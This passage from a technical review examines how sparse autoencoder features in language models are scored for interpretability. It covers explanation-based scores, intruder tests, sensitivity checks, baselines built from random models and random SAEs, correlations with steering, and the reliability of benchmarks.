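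Heavy tails can't fully explain the 2023 ranking, though. In all three models, ICA directions had heavier tails than the directions of public SAEs, so if tails alone determined the ranking, ICA should have scored higher than the SAEs on Pythia. Part of the reason it didn't may be that the tail comparison measured SAE directions without their thresholds, which make a feature's activity much more concentrated. The patterns of activity across tokens also differ. In one example sentence, SAE features mostly peaked on single tokens, while a financial ICA direction stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". A simulator has to predict activity token by token, so a short phrase may be enough for the SAE feature but too vague for the ICA direction.

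There is no evidence yet that a better-fitted ICA would have matched the SAE in the early layers of Pythia-70M, so the 2023 ranking stands, although its ICA baseline was weaker than it seemed. Better fitting also can't give standard ICA more than one direction per dimension. That limits it to 2,304 directions in Gemma 2 2B, while the public SAE in the same probing test had about 16,000 features.

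## Does a high score show that a feature was learned by the model?

A high score does not on its own show that the model learned the feature. It means that a short explanation predicts fairly well where the feature is active, and people who rate the explanations mostly agree with the scores. But SAEs trained on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, often scored about as well as SAEs trained on fully trained models.

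### What the score tracks

Paulo and colleagues checked their scores against human ratings of 81 explanations. Raters compared each explanation with at least five passages and rated each match from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (the explanation describes the tokens that activate the feature). Fuzzing scores correlated best with the human ratings (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). These correlations are high enough for comparing averages, but a score could still differ from the human rating for many individual features.

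Each score depends on both the feature and its explanation, so a bad explanation can give a good feature a low score. One feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to text about food, often leftovers. The explainer model described it in roughly those terms when given the feature's strongest activations, and that explanation scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. When given a random sample of activations, the same model wrote a vague sentence about words that "signal possession or quantity", which scored 0.57 and 0.54, barely above chance.

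Explanations based only on a feature's strongest activations can also be misleading. For a feature that responds to "buffer", the explanation written from top examples described only the concept of a buffer and scored 0.80 on fuzzing. An explanation written from examples at all levels of activity also mentioned "buff" and "Buffy", and scored 0.95. Across more than 500 features, the median fuzzing score was 0.73 for explanations from top examples and 0.77 for explanations from all levels. The explanations from top examples were better at ruling out passages that do not activate the feature, but they failed more often on its weaker activations. The main 2023 scores relied on top fragments, so this failure would mostly not show up in them.

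A better writer doesn't seem to raise the scores much. On 100 features, explanations written by people had median scores of 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, about the same as those written by Llama 3.1 70B. The human explanations did score higher on simulation (0.36 to 0.29) and, by a smaller margin, on a measure of how similar each passage is to the explanation (0.71 to 0.67).

### Poor explanations and poor features

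Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, left out the explanation. They showed a judge five short passages, four that activate the feature at a similar strength and one, the intruder, that does not. The judge has to pick the intruder, and would be right 20% of the time by guessing. If the judge can do this reliably, the feature has a recognisable meaning, whether or not anyone can put it into a sentence.

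Human judges found the intruder 65% of the time on 56 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They were right more than 80% of the time for a third of the features, and less than 30% for about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. None of the explanation-based scores agreed this closely with people, though here the people and the model were doing the same task. Accuracy was lower on weak activations but still well above chance, so weak activations often carry some of the feature's meaning.

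A feature that does well on this test but badly on fuzzing probably has a poor explanation. If it does badly on both, the problem is more likely the feature itself, though it may still have a clear effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma produce words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. For such cases they proposed intervention scoring, which compares text the model writes with and without the feature boosted, and measures how much more plausible the boosted text makes the explanation. Features with low fuzzing scores scored slightly higher on this measure than those with high fuzzing scores.

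The opposite error, a high score for an unreliable feature, is harder to spot. Detection scoring uses randomly chosen inactive passages, which would rarely include harmful requests, so a feature explained as "harmful requests" could score well even if it fails to activate on many of them.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether features fail to activate on text similar to passages that activate them. They gave 15 passages that activate a feature to GPT-4.1 mini, without an explanation of the feature, and had it write ten more of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. Among the features they tested from a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million features, 1,347 had an automated score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated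 on a fifth or fewer.

Poor-quality passages do not seem to explain the failures. Raters who did not know where each passage came from judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The team had to exclude about four-fifths of the features it sampled, mostly because they were too rare or did not respond to shortened passages. The remaining features may have been simpler than average, so unreliable features may be more common overall than among the features tested.

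Across all features tested, the correlation between sensitivity and the automated score was only 0.24. Part of the mismatch came from noise in the automated score, since most features with high sensitivity and low scores looked interpretable on inspection. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, whereas automated scores tend to rise.

### Three random baselines

Sensitivity shows whether a feature is reliable, but not whether it reflects anything the model learned. To test this, researchers have replaced different parts of the system with random numbers and measured how far the score falls.

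Paulo and colleagues applied an untrained SAE to the trained Gemma 2 9B. The SAE had 131,072 random directions, and they kept the 50 most active at each token. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues instead randomised the language model and trained SAEs on it in the usual way.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used the real model and trained SAEs with some weights held at or near their random starting values. These SAEs have encoder directions, which determine when each feature is active, and separate decoder directions, which rebuild the model's activations. The 2023 SAEs used one matrix for both.

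| Study | Random part | Model | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | The whole SAE | Gemma 2 9B | Median fuzzing accuracy | 0.55, against 0.76 for a trained SAE |
| Heap and colleagues | The language model | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | Fuzzing, area under the ROC curve | Often similar to the trained model |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Decoder directions, kept near a random start | Gemma 2 2B | Mean detection accuracy | 0.88, against 0.90 for normal training |
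| Korznikov and colleagues | Encoder directions, fixed at a random start | Gemma 2 2B | Detection accuracy | About 30% of features above 0.7 |

The scores can be compared only within a study. For example, the area under the ROC curve is the probability that the judge rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, which is not the same as accuracy.

The untrained SAE did little better than random explanations, which had a median of 0.51. So a high average score is good evidence that the SAE has learned something from the activations it was trained on. It is much weaker evidence that the language model learned anything, because Heap and colleagues' randomised models also produced high scores.

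### Why random models score well

Heap and colleagues replaced each model's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and also tested the models' weights from before training. They scored 100 features per SAE. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and randomised models overlapped.

A model with random weights still gives every occurrence of a word the same starting vector, and later layers carry traces of that vector. One feature from an untrained Pythia-6.9B is active on "papers", whether the text concerns abrasive papers, essays or vehicle documents. A feature like this is very easy to explain. As a control, the team replaced the starting vectors with fresh noise at every token, so a word no longer had a consistent vector, and scores fell to near chance.

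A short calculation shows how such structure can survive random processing. Suppose that an activation vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of concept strengths, nearly all zero, and the columns of D are the concepts' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few concepts are active, and only their directions have changed, from the columns of D to those of WD. An SAE can be trained to find the new directions just as it could the old ones. Real models also contain nonlinear functions, but in the team's small experiments, random nonlinear networks also preserved sparse structure and sometimes seemed to increase it. The team left open which effect matters more in language models.

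The 2023 comparison applied every method to the same trained model, so this result does not change their ranking. But it suggests that SAEs may have led in the early layers partly because they are good at isolating single words, since the residual stream there is still close to the word vectors.

### How much do these baselines undermine the scores?

The problem may be smaller in the kind of model that Cunningham and colleagues used. Heap and colleagues report that small randomised models, such as Pythia-70M, scored relatively low, and that the gap between trained and randomised models narrowed at larger sizes. They also cite Bricken and colleagues, who found that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. But Heap and colleagues describe the trained and randomised score curves for Pythia-70M as similar, so the gap there is probably modest.

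Features from trained and random models also differ in ways the average score doesn't show. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0. The currency feature from the 2023 team's early tests has an entropy of about 1.57 bits on the string of three prices, because the three currency signs have nearly equal shares of its activity. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer as features became less tied to single words. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

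A high score is better evidence of learning for a feature that responds to many different tokens than for one that detects a single word. In randomised models, features that responded to many tokens tended to score worse, while the trained model had some that scored well. Responding to many tokens (high entropy) isn't a sign of learning by itself, since features of the noise control also had high entropy and could not be explained.

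The near-random decoder is a weaker challenge than its score of 0.88 suggests. Korznikov and colleagues required each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. At that limit, a direction v of length one can be written as

v = 0.8s + 0.6u

where s is the random start and u is a learned direction of length one at right angles to it. If u matches a concept's direction, v has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the limit leaves plenty of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that none of the 73,728 starting directions is likely to lie within 0.8 of any given concept. That rules out a close match but not a partial one.

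They also tried stricter limits. With a limit of 0.95, the learned part can have a length of at most 0.31, and single-feature sparse probing accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64. This shows that sparse probing requires little movement in the decoder. They did not report automated scores for these limits.

More importantly, the automated score depends on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and it was still trained. When the team fixed the encoder directions at random values instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, whereas the normal SAE averaged 0.90. Paulo and colleagues' untrained SAE, in which random directions also determined when features were active, scored low too.

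Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues also do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

Some other measures do better on at least one of these checks. Paulo and colleagues' intervention scores clearly separated a trained SAE from an untrained one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar check on SAEs for CLIP, a model that links images and text. Scores for how well features match concepts in human-labelled images dropped sharply when the SAE was untrained, but a score meant to measure whether features have a single meaning hardly changed. Neither study tried a randomised model, so we don't know whether these measures would pass that check, on which the usual scores did worst.

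### Do higher scores predict more useful features?

SAEs can be used for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the residual stream to push the model's output towards a concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared each SAE's average automated score with how well it steered the model. The steering score, from 0 to 2, combines a judge model's ratings of the steered text for presence of the concept, obedience to the instruction and fluency.

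SAEs with higher automated scores tended to steer somewhat better. The Kendall rank correlation was 0.30, so in about 65% of pairs the SAE with the higher automated score also steered better. Some of this correlation may come from sparsity, which can affect both scores. Among SAEs with similar numbers of active features, the average correlation was 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. Steering was poor overall, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 on the three models.

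Choosing features by how much they change the model's next-token probabilities raised those averages to between 0.29 and 0.40. An SAE's automated interpretability score did not predict how much it gained from this selection (correlation −0.07). This does not establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the features that steer best. They measured each SAE's percentage improvement over its own starting steering score, and an SAE that starts low can improve by a large percentage and still steer worse than others. They also compared whole SAEs, so we can't tell from their result whether the higher-scoring features within one SAE steer better.

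*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested how reliable the automated score in *SAEBench* is. Five runs on the same SAE with different random seeds gave a mean score of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. From this, Chanin estimates that the scores of two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. The difference between Korznikov and colleagues' normal and near-random SAEs is 0.02, only slightly larger, and it comes from one run on 200 features with a different protocol. Chanin's runs also measured the stability of the average score over an SAE's features, not of any single feature's score.

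The score was less helpful for choosing between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. The differences between their automated scores were too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs and checkpoints.

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin could check for this in several other benchmarks by using artificial activations built from known features, but automated scoring can't be checked this way because it needs real text, which the artificial features don't have. Korznikov and colleagues used this kind of artificial data to test SAEs directly. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of four SAE designs found only 7% to 9% of the 3,200 true features, nearly all of them common ones, even though their reconstructions captured 71% of the variance.
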